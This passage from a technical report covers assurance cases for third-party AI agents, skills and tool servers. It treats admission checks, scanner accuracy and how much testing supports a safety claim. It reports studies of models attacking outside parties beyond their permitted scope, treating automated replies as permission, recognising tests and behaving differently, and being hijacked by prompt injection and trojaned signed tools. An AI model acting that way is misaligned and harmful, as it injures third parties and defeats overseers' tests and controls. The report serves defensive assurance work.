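Finally, the argument wasn't sound, because Google DeepMind's researchers and the reviewers had both identified defeaters that remained unresolved. The researchers listed concerns that the stealth tests were less realistic than actual use, that extra tools and memory might give the model abilities it lacked in the tests, and that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The reviewers found that the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

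RobotCorp therefore had to make its own argument. The team narrowed the proposed use from the whole company to product developers writing code. It also expanded the system under examination to include the software development process and the robots themselves. The new argument relied mainly on checks that the agent's code must pass before it enters a product, and on physical limits that protect people whatever the robot's software does. The company could also suspend the agent and withdraw its work. The team dropped an inherited assumption that oversight that works for employees also works for an AI, because nobody had tested it.

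They still couldn't justify deploying the agent, so they changed the decision. RobotCorp's head of product development would now decide whether to keep investing in the safeguards and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. Barrett and colleagues consider this kind of change typical of real projects.

The main claim in the new draft is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The draft assigns half of the 1 in 10,000 to human malice and a quarter to mistakes, both of which it leaves to separate safety cases, so 1 in 40,000 remains for scheming. It assigns this entire amount to harm that reaches people through RobotCorp's products and sets no figure for harm the agent might do directly to the company's own systems, so the numbers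 don't yet support the total. Of the 18 defeaters on the team's list, 17 were still unresolved in some form, including the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target.

The trial is more convincing about the problems with reuse than about the replacement. The mismatches in setting and harm threshold come from comparing a published document with a customer's needs, which doesn't require a deployment. But the trial provides no evidence on whether RobotCorp's safeguards would work.

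Barrett and colleagues recommend that model developers supply three things that customers can use:

- application conditions, including the assumptions under which a safety claim holds and the customer's obligations;
- an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, including how reliable it is;
- results of capability tests in a form that helps customers set the strength of their controls, with each result tied to an identified configuration.

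The trial shows why customers need the second item. When the team compared its draft with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisations, it found possibilities missing from the draft, including that an AI might influence employees or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems. A developer that has studied its model for months is better placed to list such possibilities than a customer starting from scratch.

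Customers' task would be easier if a developer could show that its model was unable to cause harm whatever the oversight, or that it was aligned and so wouldn't try. Barrett and colleagues know of no assurance case that shows a model is aligned. They expect that arguments that a model is unable to cause harm will stop working for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. This leaves customers to design their own controls, which the team found difficult.

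A provider on an AI platform is often one of these customers. The travel agency probably built its booking agent on another company's model, so its component case needs support from the model developer. If the developer supplies no component case, the agency can't substitute its own promises. It has to argue that the agent stays within its limits even if the model misbehaves, or tell the platform that this part of the argument has no support.

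### The contents of a component case

The older standards and the RobotCorp trial suggest nine items for a component case. The table gives invented entries for the booking agent.

| Item | Example for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Agent version 4.2, with the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Claim | Committed spending stays within the approved total |
| Harm threshold | Any overspend, even of 1 EUR, counts as a failure |
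| Assumptions of use | Prices are in euros; fees are at most 3% and don't change after booking |
| Duties on the host | Report the remaining budget before each booking; tell the agency about every overspend |
| Evidence | Test bookings, with the number of failures and the conditions of the tests |
| Known failure modes | The agent sometimes overlooks local taxes that hotels collect on arrival |
| Open defeaters | All the test hotels were in three countries |
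| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or any earlier change of configuration |

The configuration has to include more than the component's version number. RobotCorp's claim applied to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions, and it required new checks before a changed agent could regain its full rights. A booking agent that gains access to a new hotel database has a different configuration, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

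The harm threshold should define harm in terms that the host can compare with its own limit. This is easy for spending but harder for privacy. A provider that promises "no serious data leak" tells the operator very little, because the provider may mean a stolen database, while the travel platform would count a single leaked passport copy as a failure. RobotCorp's team avoided this problem in its draft by replacing "severe harm" with amounts of money and numbers of people.

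Assumptions of use and duties on the host are both conditions, but the operator supports them differently. It can check an assumption, such as prices being in euros, once. A duty such as reporting the remaining budget must be performed before each booking for as long as the agent is connected, so the operator's own case needs evidence that the reporting works. A provider can make its component look safer by adding duties, because each one moves part of the problem to the host, so operators should compare providers on how many duties they impose as well as on the strength of their claims.

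Known failure modes and open defeaters are also easy to confuse. The agency's agent overlooks some local taxes, which is a known failure mode, and the operator can respond by keeping part of the budget in reserve. The open defeater in the table is a gap in the evidence, because nobody has checked whether the agent works well in a fourth country. The operator could ask for more tests or restrict the agent to the three countries.

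A provider competing for customers has an obvious reason to keep both lists short, but disclosure can save a lot of work. Google DeepMind's researchers had published some of the defeaters in their own argument, so RobotCorp's team could see early that it needed another approach, and it stopped developing branches of the argument once it found serious defeaters against them. An operator should be suspicious of a component case that lists no defeaters.

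The last entry in the table limits how long the claim is valid. The 61508 Association lists hardware and software versions, scope, limitations and any expiry date among the minimum contents of a certificate. It also advises that if a certificate is several years old, buyers should ask what checks have taken place. AI components change faster, so an operator might reasonably ask the same question after a few months.

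Software could check some of these items without human help, comparing the version, fee range and expiry date with the host's requirements as ConSerts do. It can't judge whether tests in three countries are enough, or whether a known failure matters to this family. In Fraunhofer IESE's method, engineers derive each ConSert from an ordinary assurance case. The main claim becomes the guarantee, and each point where the argument relies on another system becomes a demand. The reasoning and most of the evidence stay in the original document. A more ambitious format, the Digital Dependability Identity, is meant to carry requirements, arguments and evidence together in machine-readable form, but Fraunhofer IESE hasn't yet fully integrated ConSerts into it.

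A person therefore has to read the rest of the component case before the software can rely on its conditions. If a user connects the booking agent during a task, the operator's staff should already have reviewed the agent's case and decided which guarantees the platform will accept. The software then only has to check whether the conditions for those guarantees hold at that moment.

### Evidence that the provider wants to keep secret

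The travel agency may not want to publish its agent's instructions, its test cases or its agreements with hotels. It can keep many of these private, but it must show the operator the configuration, assumptions, duties and known failure modes, because the operator can't meet a condition it doesn't know about. The agency can identify its instructions by a version number without showing their text. It can also report the number of test bookings, the test conditions and the number of failures without revealing the individual tests.

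The operator still has to rely on the agency's account of its own tests. Industrial suppliers address this by letting an independent assessor examine the confidential material. The 61508 Association recommends assessing each part separately, in addition to the whole system, because the assessor needs access to the maker's processes, design and analysis. The assessor should then check that the safety manual contains everything the buyer needs and is correct for the stated conditions. The buyer never sees the design, but learns how to use the part safely from a manual that the assessor has checked against it.

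The quality of this arrangement depends on the assessor. National accreditation bodies check the competence and impartiality of some assessors, but accreditation is voluntary in this field. The association warns that even accredited assessors make mistakes, and that audits are intermittent and cover only samples. Assessing AI agents would be harder still, because an agent's confidential instructions reveal much less about its behaviour than a circuit diagram reveals about a sensor's.

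The provider and the operator could also write the component case together. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) recommend this for government bodies that buy AI from industry, based on interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They also propose contract clauses that require suppliers to be open about their systems' properties. They found that concerns about copyright and intellectual property kept suppliers from being fully transparent about where their data came from.

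A security agency buying one important system can manage such a collaboration, although Powell and Oswald note that suppliers also have significant bargaining power. A platform with thousands of plugins could do it for a few providers at most, perhaps those that handle payments or passports. Powell and Oswald also consider customers who have no relationship with the supplier and must collect and assess all the evidence themselves. An operator is usually in this position when a user installs a free plugin from an unknown developer. The component case may then consist of a version number and a one-paragraph description, and the operator has to assume that the plugin comes with no guarantees.

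## What signatures, attestation and marketplace review establish

Admission is the decision to let a particular version of a component connect. Before making it, the operator can collect its own evidence, even about a free plugin from an unknown developer. It can check who signed the plugin, run a scanner on it or ask someone to read the code. Each kind of evidence supports a narrow claim that is easy to confuse with a broader one. Every row of the table is for a favourable result.

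| Evidence | Claim it supports | Nearest claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | The holder of this key published exactly these files | The files do only what the publisher describes |
| Signed build record | This build service made the package from that source code | The source code is harmless |
| Remote attestation | This machine had loaded this software when the host asked | The software handles data properly |
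| Scanner's verdict | This version of the scanner found nothing it looks for | The component is safe |
| Human review | A reviewer examined this version and found no reason to reject it | There was nothing to find |
| Formal capability check | The operations that the checker can extract stay within the declared capabilities | The component uses those capabilities harmlessly |

### Signatures, build records and running software

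A publisher signs a release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the files since. For the travel platform, a valid signature rules out tampering with the itinerary skill on its way from the publisher. Many skills lack this protection. Bhardwaj reports that OpenClaw's marketplace required no signature, formal review or declaration of capabilities for publication. If the platform doesn't know the publisher, a signature proves little more than that the same publisher released the previous version.

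A signed build record identifies the source code, the build process and the resulting package, so it can link the code that a reviewer read to the file that the operator installs. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, grades packages partly by the strength of this evidence. Even a complete and accurate build record does not show that the program is harmless.

Signatures and build records describe files, but the provider of a remote server usually gives the operator no files to check. Remote attestation can partly fill this gap. Security hardware in the server records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software the machine loads. The host sends a random number, and the hardware signs the number and the hash together so nobody can reuse an old answer. The host then compares the hash with the one it expects.

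These kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose an independent assessor reads the payment company's source code in confidence, a build record connects that code to a package with a known hash, and remote attestation shows that the company's server has loaded that package. The operator then has good reason to believe the reviewed code is running, without having seen it. But the evidence doesn't cover what happens to data after it leaves that server. Similarly, if the booking agent depends on a model that another company hosts, attestation of the travel agency's machine doesn't cover that model.

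### Attested tool-server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) uses "attested" in a weaker sense, to mean a signed statement about a server rather than a measurement of its software. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes a security-hardened gateway for AI agents and wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for email, calendars and files. Connecting in the usual way would have offered the model every tool on those servers, including any that delete messages.

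The proposed extension to MCP adds a clearance assertion, a document that the provider signs offline and publishes at a fixed address on its server. It contains the server's identity, publisher and version, and the level of sensitive data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "confidential". The host's operator keeps a separate list of trusted keys and the levels each key may be used to certify. The strict version of Enclawed's product locks this list at startup, so a manipulated agent can't add a key later.

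Before the host calls any tool, it fetches the document and makes eight checks, stopping at the first failure:

1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signing key and includes a signature.
3. The key is on the operator's list.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The operator has approved the key for the claimed level.
6. The signature matches the document's contents.
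7. The claimed level is at least as high as the task requires.
8. If the document lists the hosts it applies to, the connected server is one of them.

The fifth check limits how far a provider can vouch for itself, because the operator has decided in advance how much to trust each key. The last check stops an attacker from copying a genuine document to another server. The list of hosts is optional, though, so an operator that relies on this protection should require the list.

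Passing all eight checks admits the server but none of its tools. The operator lists the tools the agent may use, and the host refuses any other tool before contacting the server, even if the server offers it and the model tries to call it. The host repeats the clearance check for each call and records its decisions in a log that reveals later tampering. This is how the strict version works. In the open version, a failed clearance check produces only a warning and the host may continue, so an assurance case that cites the checks has to specify the version.

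Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 names meant to get a forbidden tool past the host, and 14,378 forged assertions. The host rejected them all. Metere explains that a more capable model would do no better, because the host accepts only exact names and the model has no trusted signing key. The tests therefore check the implementation more than the design. A separate, much smaller set of adversarial tests was more informative, because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version that led to the eighth check. All of these results come from the vendor.

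Public MCP servers, including Google's, don't yet publish clearance assertions. Enclawed relies instead on its own signed connector, which names the Gmail server and the permitted tools. Google has therefore vouched for nothing in the example that motivated the work. The connector is evidence that Enclawed chose the server deliberately and restricted its tools.

Admission also leaves a lot to later monitoring. The assertion includes a version number but no hash of the server's code, so the code could change while the assertion stays the same. A tool's description or inputs could also change during a session. For example, a hotel search could start asking for passport numbers. Metere proposes a separate monitor that records each tool's definition when the host first sees it and compares later definitions with it. The monitor relies on admission to establish whose tools it is recording. Neither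 mechanism would detect a permitted tool that misbehaves while its definition stays the same. On the travel platform, a valid assertion would support the claim that instructions go to a server vouched for with the payment company's key, but not the claim that each charge stays within its limit, which the host's argument requires.

### Trojans inside signed tools

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested what a validly signed tool can do with the data it receives. The paper assumes that an attacker controls the tool's entire release, including its updates and the outside packages it depends on. The tool does its advertised job, so it passes functional tests, but hidden code in it leaks data.

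In the paper's main example, an agent gives a text-recognition tool a salary sheet and later an invoice. The tool is allowed to send the invoice to an outside service that is cleared for financial documents. Hidden code in the tool adds the salary sheet to the same request. The signature is valid and the destination is permitted, but the service receives a salary sheet it isn't cleared for.

Aun and colleagues ran tools of this kind in six-call sessions containing personnel, board, finance and public documents, with three trials for each combination of tool and defence. Signature checks alone didn't stop a tool from sending data directly to an unlisted server. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files a tool can open and which servers it can contact, blocked this in every trial when its network controls were on. It didn't stop the tool that carried over earlier documents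 in any trial under any of the seven configurations. Aun and colleagues don't consider this a bug, because MCPGuard controls where data may go and isn't meant to control which data goes there. The team also generated 91 variants of the hidden code. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. Three trials per combination would be too few to judge a language model's behaviour, but these tools ran fixed code, and the pattern is what one would expect.

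Their own defence runs each call in disposable copies of the tool, and each copy receives only the data that its destination may see. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences and a reduced version of their own. They also prove that a destination can't learn anything from data it has no clearance for. The proof assumes that the copies are properly isolated and that the process they start from has never held user data. It covers only disclosure, excluding leaks through timing, so a signed payment tool could still charge the wrong amount.

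If the travel platform used one signed document reader for both passports and hotel receipts, the operator would need more than the signature and a list of permitted destinations to support its passport claim. It would also have to show that the passport never reaches a process that later sends receipts elsewhere.

### Declared and actual capabilities

An operator that has a component's files can compare the capabilities the component declares with those its contents appear to need. This is a form of static analysis, which examines software without running it. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, covers eight types of resource, including files, the network and shell commands, with four levels of access (none, read, write and admin). It infers the level needed for each resource from a skill's contents. For instance, a web address implies at least read access to the network, and an upload command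 implies write access. The skill passes if the inferred level is no higher than the declared level for every resource.

Suppose the itinerary skill declares read access to the network so it can look up museum opening hours. If one of its scripts contains an upload command, the inferred level is higher than the declared one and the skill fails. But if the skill had declared write access, it would pass even if it uploaded the family's passport.

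Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes SkillFortify's check can't exceed its declared capabilities in any run. The proof relies on the inferred capability level being at least as high as the level the skill uses, and the declared level being at least as high as the inferred one. The inferred level is only reliable for operations that SkillFortify can extract from the skill's files, which excludes any that the skill assembles at runtime. It also doesn't account for how a language model interprets the skill's instructions. Bhardwaj acknowledges both limits and warns against treating the theorem as a guarantee that the tool detects malware.

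Bhardwaj tested detection separately on 540 computer-generated skills, half of them malicious. SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Twelve of the 20 it missed relied on names that imitated or collided with those of other packages, and nobody could detect that from the skill's contents alone.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a method for finding capabilities that a skill has but does not declare, and capabilities that it declares but does not use. The method analyses code with conventional program analysis and prose with a language model, then sorts the findings into 29 capabilities. Undeclared capabilities matter more for security, while declared but unused ones often come from copied templates. The method assumes that the 29 capabilities cover all relevant behaviour, that the code analysis reliably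 finds the patterns it looks for, and that the language model and its prompts stay fixed. Even then, the model's answers can vary between runs.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them, or 91.0% on a broader count. An operator that rejected every skill with a mismatch would therefore reject most of them. An automated classifier attributed 81.1% of the 163,754 mismatches it labelled to oversight, including some ambiguous cases, and 18.9% to hostile intent. It judged 10% of undeclared capabilities involving files to be hostile, compared with 56% of those involving credentials. An operator could reasonably ask for a corrected declaration when the undeclared capability involves files and a human review when it involves credentials. However, the analysis doesn't record where data goes, so it can't distinguish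 a skill that sends a passport to a consulate from one that sends it to a thief.

A stronger guarantee would require a proof about the skill's behaviour as a whole. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes labelling skills as unverified, declared, tested or formal. For the "declared" label, a trusted signer examines the skill and stakes their reputation on its effects staying within its declared capabilities. The "formal" label requires a machine-checkable proof, which the proposal describes as "aspirational". A companion paper by Metere, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), sets out methods for producing such a proof. The companion paper first has to define what "behaviour" means for a text that a model interprets.

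### Vulnerable and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, whereas a malicious skill is designed to cause harm. For example, an itinerary skill is vulnerable if it leaves a copy of the user's passport in a folder that other programs can open, and malicious if it uploads the copy to the skill's author. Audits that count vulnerable skills produce very different figures from audits that count malicious ones.

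*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of its detector's warnings were correct, and the detector caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers 98,380 skills and excludes weaknesses due to negligence. It reports 4,287 suspicious skills and confirms 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or 0.16% of the total. In *MalSkills* (2026), manual review confirmed 400 malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000, or 0.27%.

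The confirmed counts are minimums because the researchers checked only skills that had already raised suspicion. *Technical Report* (2026) documents 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, but its team didn't have time to review everything its detectors flagged. By contrast, Wu and colleagues predict that 8.8% of the OpenClaw skills they scanned are malicious, but that figure comes from a classifier and nobody has confirmed the individual cases. The counts also depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub repositories come mostly from a few large campaigns.

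The two findings should affect an assurance case differently. A vulnerability is a specific defeater, and the provider may be able to fix it while the rest of its component case stands. If the provider is malicious, the operator can't rely on any of its statements, including test results that looked fine.

### How well scanners and reviewers do

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, audited the three scanners whose results appear on ClawHub, which listed 65,175 skills in June 2026. One scanner uses a language model, another uses static analysis, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus products. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports a similar result for a slightly larger snapshot. Of the 35,600 skills with any warning, 81.9% had a warning from only one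 scanner and 468 had warnings from all three.

Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is wrong, and they may be looking for different problems. Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settle their differences by discussion. After weighting, the scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills the reviewers flagged. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved human attention, which is a broader category than malware, and the estimates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned versions. Despite these limits, a scanner's approval is a weak basis for admitting a skill, because even the best scanner missed about 39% of the skills the reviewers flagged.

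Other scanners catch more but raise many false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*, one scanner detected 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of about 4,000 harmless ones. Another detected only 8.7% of the malicious skills. Attackers who try to evade a scanner can often succeed.

Because malicious skills are rare, even a fairly good scanner changes the odds less than its headline accuracy suggests. Wu and colleagues' detector caught 93% of malicious skills in a test set of 906, but only 64% of the 44 real malicious skills in that set, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Suppose 16 in 10,000 skills are malicious, roughly the confirmed rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. At 64%, the detector would catch about 10 of them and also flag about 220 harmless skills. A clean result would lower the chance that a skill is malicious from 16 to about 6 in 10,000. Most of the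 operator's confidence would still come from the rarity of malicious skills, which is weak evidence of safety if an attacker has chosen this platform because it handles passports.

Human reviewers can remove many of the scanner's false alarms. In *MalSkills*, they confirmed 400 of the 620 flagged skills as malicious and cleared the rest, but they didn't look for malicious skills that the scanner had missed. Of the 400, 262 were in registries that claim to have their own security checks, so a marketplace listing is poor evidence that anyone has reviewed a skill carefully. A star doesn't show that the person who gave it had read the skill, and 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment, although 85.06% of the readable skills contained signs of privileged actions such as running commands or using credentials.

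### Evidence from a provider that wants admission

The travel agency earns money if the platform admits its booking agent, and it decides which tests to report. Its evidence still has some value. The operator can check a version number or a hash itself, and an admission that the agent overlooks local taxes is believable because it makes the agent look worse. Favourable test results deserve less weight because the operator doesn't know how the agency chose the cases or what happened in the unreported tests.

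Even a candid developer's results may not carry over to other data. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on its benchmark, but the harmless skills there contained nothing suspicious by design. Bhardwaj warns that real skills would be a harder test, because legitimate ones routinely run programs and use the network. Independent assessors can supply a harder test. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three off-the-shelf scanners on 9,740 skills they had collected from many public sources, 7,505 of them malicious. The scanners that rarely flagged harmless skills caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones, and the more sensitive scanner raised many false alarms.

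Assessors also need test cases from outside the provider's own collection, preferably including some that resemble the platform's traffic. Wang and colleagues trained three detectors, and the strongest did well on a random test portion of the collection but flagged 62.4% of the harmless skills from sources it hadn't seen in training. An assessor who only reruns the provider's tests would miss a gap like this. Even with outside cases, the labels may be wrong. Wang and colleagues had to exclude 34 skills because some sources had labelled the same content malicious and others harmless.

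Under the scheme in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the platform rejects any label that the signer has no authority to give. An operator could apply the same rule to component cases, accepting the travel agency's signature for the agent's version, assumptions of use and known failures, but requiring an independent assessor's signature for the claim that the agent stays within budget. Nobody is likely to pay to have a free plugin assessed, so under the scheme the plugin would remain "unverified" and a person would have to approve each irreversible action.

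## What testing can show about a component whose behaviour varies

Before admitting the booking agent, the travel platform can run it on sample bookings and count how often it exceeds the approved total. Because the agent may act differently each time, the count is only an estimate of how often the agent fails.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of bookings and the runs are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

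- (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in 10,000 bookings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| about 29,960 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if the travel agency reports 300 test bookings without overspending, the agent could still overspend on one booking in a hundred. Even if it overspent on only one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 independent bookings would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%.

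The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test series would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what the operator knew before the test.

Running a long task many times is very expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure how well models can hack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 29,960 runs would cost about $5 million. A hotel booking is a much shorter task, but few makers of free plugins would pay even $50,000 for testing.

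The provider must also report every run. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the agency would need 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. If the agency fixes the fault, it has a new version and must start counting again. If it tries ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete 300 bookings without a failure. The agency could then submit that version with a clean record, even though it is no more reliable than the others.

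The formula also assumes that the agency chose the number of runs in advance. AISI offers a tool called optstop that stops a test when the estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save money, but the operator then needs a bound that accounts for the stopping rule.

### Test inputs and real use

The bound applies only to bookings like those in the test. All the agency's test hotels were in three countries, so the test contains no evidence about bookings elsewhere. If those make up 5% of the platform's bookings, they could all fail, and the failure rate over all bookings could be as high as 6%, with about 1% from the tested countries and 5% from the others.

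To cover bookings elsewhere, the operator could draw test trips at random from its customers' past requests. OpenAI did something similar before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, running a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Such a test reflects how OpenAI's staff use the model much better than invented puzzles would, though it reveals little about hotel bookings.

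### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The 1% bound doesn't cover prompt injection, because an attacker can keep trying emails until one works. The operator therefore needs a separate test in which people or programs try to make the agent misbehave.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition of this kind. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let participants write part of one item that the agent would read. In most scenarios, the planted text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without leaving any sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

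These rates are per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the most resistant model would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 tries. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with older models, reports results for a selected set of attacks. A single try made the models violate a policy in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and with ten tries the figure was close to 100% for most models.

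Unlike many real attackers, participants in the 2026 competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of real-world frequency. An operator still shouldn't treat 0.5% as a ceiling, because a determined attacker can make many attempts and adapt them to the agent's replies.

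Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested agents in a setting closer to a platform with third-party tools, using 16 MCP servers with 75 tools. They changed only the model that chose which tools to call. They wrote five variants of each of 25 types of attack and ran each variant three times on nine models, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Across the 3,375 trials, attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Attacks that came through a tool server succeeded in 62.5% of trials.

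COPEX's rates are much higher than the competition's, partly because the two count different things. The competition counted every failed idea, while Birhan and colleagues checked whether each scenario would exercise the intended attack and kept only those that would. Some of their attacks also didn't depend on the model's decisions. One redirected the connection to a server without the model seeing it and succeeded against all nine models, so a provider can't prevent it by choosing a more careful model.

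The scoring method also affected the results. Birhan and colleagues scored ten attack types by checking logs and similar records, and used a language model as judge for the other 15. The two methods gave different success rates for the six attack types they scored both ways. They also counted 25 trials that ended in a provider error as failed attacks. Those trials barely change an average of 64.4%, but an operator counting clean runs should exclude them because the agent never faced the attack.

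### Runs that share a cause of failure

If the agency's 300 test bookings were ten trips repeated 30 times each, they might provide much less information than 300 different trips. For example, if the agent always overlooks the hotel tax in certain cities, 30 bookings in one of those cities would reveal no more than a single booking would. In the worst case, the agency has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

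The operator should therefore ask for results by scenario. With no failures in 100 scenarios, each run five times, the bound would be 0.6% if all 500 runs were independent, but 3.0% if the five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome. Repeated runs in COPEX probably often had the same outcome, because Birhan and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero.

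In real use, failures with a common cause also tend to happen close together. A mistake in the agent's fee table might cause no trouble for months, then make it overspend on every booking the night a payment company changes its charges. The average failure rate could still be low, but months of bookings without a failure would have made the operator too confident.

### Models that recognise a test

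A model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. AISI had reason to study this after July 2026, when models in its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then gave eight models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often each tried to attack an outside party (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

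Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5 had lower rates, of 1% or less. But they also raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra attempted an outside attack in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of attempts in real use could be lower.

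An operator could partly correct for this by discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test. If that removed 180 of the agency's 300 clean bookings, the remaining 120 would support a bound of 2.5%. Some of those 120 could still be runs in which the agent recognised the test without mentioning it. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra already did this, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests.

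Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in a simulation and also questioned the models directly. Six of seven models often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people, although this gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models when the question was worded differently. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary of its earlier work included an instruction not to attack. Showing that an agent can state the spending limit correctly therefore doesn't show that it will stay within the limit.

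### Replacing the model inside a component

Test results apply to the version that the provider tested, but customers can end up with a different one through an update or an attack. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes attackers replacing a repaired skill with an older, correctly signed version that still has the fault.

A provider can make an equally important change by switching models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for AISI. The researchers placed the models in difficult cybersecurity exercises that specified which systems were in scope, and ran each of the 100 scenarios five times. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so the tested models couldn't affect real systems. The researchers also switched off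 OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even if all five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome. On this test, a provider that replaced Sol with Astra would have more than quadrupled its component's failure rate without changing any of its own code. The rates for the released products could be much lower, because their classifiers are on.

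In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs, while Sol never asked. The test software always replied with the same automated message to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. If the travel platform answers agents' questions with a similar automated message, it could give a new model approval that no person intended.

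In the same ten scenarios, adding a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope also reduced Astra's attacks, from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A component's test results therefore depend on its instructions as well as its model, and a provider that rewrites a single sentence of the instructions may invalidate the results.

OpenAI's own tests favour Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Financial Express reports that Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol in the simulation on Codex tasks. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. Sol's rate also varies between AISI's tests. In an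 earlier one, Sol attempted prohibited or out-of-scope actions 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

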